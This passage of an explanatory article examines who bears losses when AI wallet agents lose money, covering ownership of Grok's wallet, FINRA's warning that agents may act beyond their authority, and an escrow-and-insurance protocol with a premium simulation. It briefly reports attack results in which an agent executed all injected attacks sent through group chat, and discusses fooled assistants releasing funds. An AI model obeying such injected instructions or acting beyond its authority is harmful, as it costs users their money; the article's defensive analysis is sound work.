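A victim has to own something to sue for its return. Under Bankr's rule, whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, so xAI is the obvious owner of Grok's wallet. The wallet's trading fees also came from posts by xAI's chatbot.

Controlling an account that a service has linked to money isn't the same as owning the money. xAI didn't ask for the wallet or administer it. The common law lets people refuse gifts, although courts usually presume that the recipient accepts a valuable one. If xAI declined the tokens, the people who had sent tokens to the wallet might have a claim, but the traders who paid fees got the trades they paid for.

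The DRB holders' legal claim looks the weakest, since owning a token doesn't normally give anyone a share in another holder's wallet. But by their own account, they did the most to recover the funds. No ruling on who owns the wallet is known, and in practice the people who took an interest in the money have decided what happens to it.

### What regulators have said

FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* on 9 December 2025. The report warns that AI agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" and that long chains of reasoning can make their actions hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to require human oversight, how to track agents' decisions and how to restrict their actions.

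The warning describes the wallet-agent problem well but doesn't cover who bears the resulting loss. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements, and it addresses brokerage firms, not companies like Bankr or people who run a bot from home. Ruppert, a FINRA executive, later said that the types of agents firms were exploring included ones that execute trades, and repeated that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

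Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concludes that a firm's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once an AI system can act instead of only writing text. That is a reasonable reading of the existing duties, because a firm that lets software trade has more to supervise, but it goes further than FINRA, which says only that agents "may call for" specific supervision.

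### A protocol that reimburses the user

No standard arrangement exists for repaying a user whose agent loses their money, though a thief can owe the money back and a company can be liable under its contract. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) overstates this by saying that nobody currently has to repay the user. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a standard called the Agentic Risk Standard, which borrows from escrow and insurance. Two of them work at t54.ai, the company that hosts the code.

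Their example is a user who wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The user's assistant and the company offering the agent agree on a $2 fee. Both sign a fingerprint of the agreement, which fixes the task, the deadline and what counts as success.
2. The fee goes into escrow, where neither side can take it alone.
3. The company asks for the $10. An underwriter, who takes on the risk of failure for a price, asks the user for a premium of $0.20 and the company for $1 of collateral.
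4. The user pays and the company locks up the collateral. If either refuses, the job stops unless the human user signs a statement accepting the full risk.
5. The software releases the $10 once it has the required signatures. If an assistant is acting for the user, it must sign, and so must either the user or the underwriter.
6. The agent exchanges the money and submits the receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.
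7. If the job succeeded, the company gets its fee and its collateral back. If it failed, the user gets the fee back and can claim for a covered loss, while the company may forfeit its collateral.

The underwriter covers the user's loss up to the agreed limit. A fooled assistant can't release the money alone, because the underwriter or the user must also sign.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) would rely on code even more heavily. It argues that because agents can't be sued, a smart contract should both hold the payment and decide disputes over it. But the people who run agents can be sued. The paper's example is also an easy case, because an agent can prove mathematically that it completed a computation. There is no such proof of whether an owner wanted to pay a stranger.

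### Pricing the risk

In their simulation, Hua and colleagues set the premium as

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

where *p* is the estimated chance of failure, *M* the money at risk, *D* the collateral and *λ* the underwriter's markup. The $0.20 premium in the example would imply a failure rate of at most 0.20 / 9, or about 2.2%.

In a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, users chose cover for 45% of the jobs when estimates were accurate and the premium had no markup, and their losses fell by 61%. When the premium doubled, they chose cover for 13% of the jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These loss figures exclude the premiums, so users' net gains were smaller.

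The underwriter with no markup lost $1,412, which Hua and colleagues take as proof that it needs one. The conclusion is right, since an insurer without a margin eventually has a run of losses it can't cover. But with accurate prices and no markup, its expected profit is zero, so this loss may just have been bad luck. An underwriter that mistook every risky job for a safe one did worse. It charged no premium, users took cover for 82% of the jobs, and it lost $67,483. High demand for insurance can therefore mean that the price is too low.

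Hua and colleagues call risk modelling the bottleneck, and wallet agents make it especially hard. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 2% of the attacks sent through most channels but all of those sent through group chat. An underwriter who didn't know which channels an agent read could be wrong about the failure probability *p* by a factor of 50. Attackers also try again after a failure, and a trick that works on one popular framework can hit many insured agents on the same day. The simulation draws each failure independently, so it doesn't test for such clustered losses.

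Insurance would also give users a reason to stage deceptions. A user could have a friend fool the agent, split the proceeds with the friend and claim the loss, and the ledger wouldn't show who controlled the receiving address. Hua and colleagues list strategic behaviour among their open problems. Collateral doesn't remove this incentive, because the company provides it, not the user.

The protocol best fits Bankr's customers, with Bankr posting the collateral, although someone would still have to decide whether a breach of unknown cause is a covered failure. AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde were run by their own makers, so there was no separate company to absorb the owner's loss. Nobody would have signed the agreement or paid the premium for Grok's wallet.
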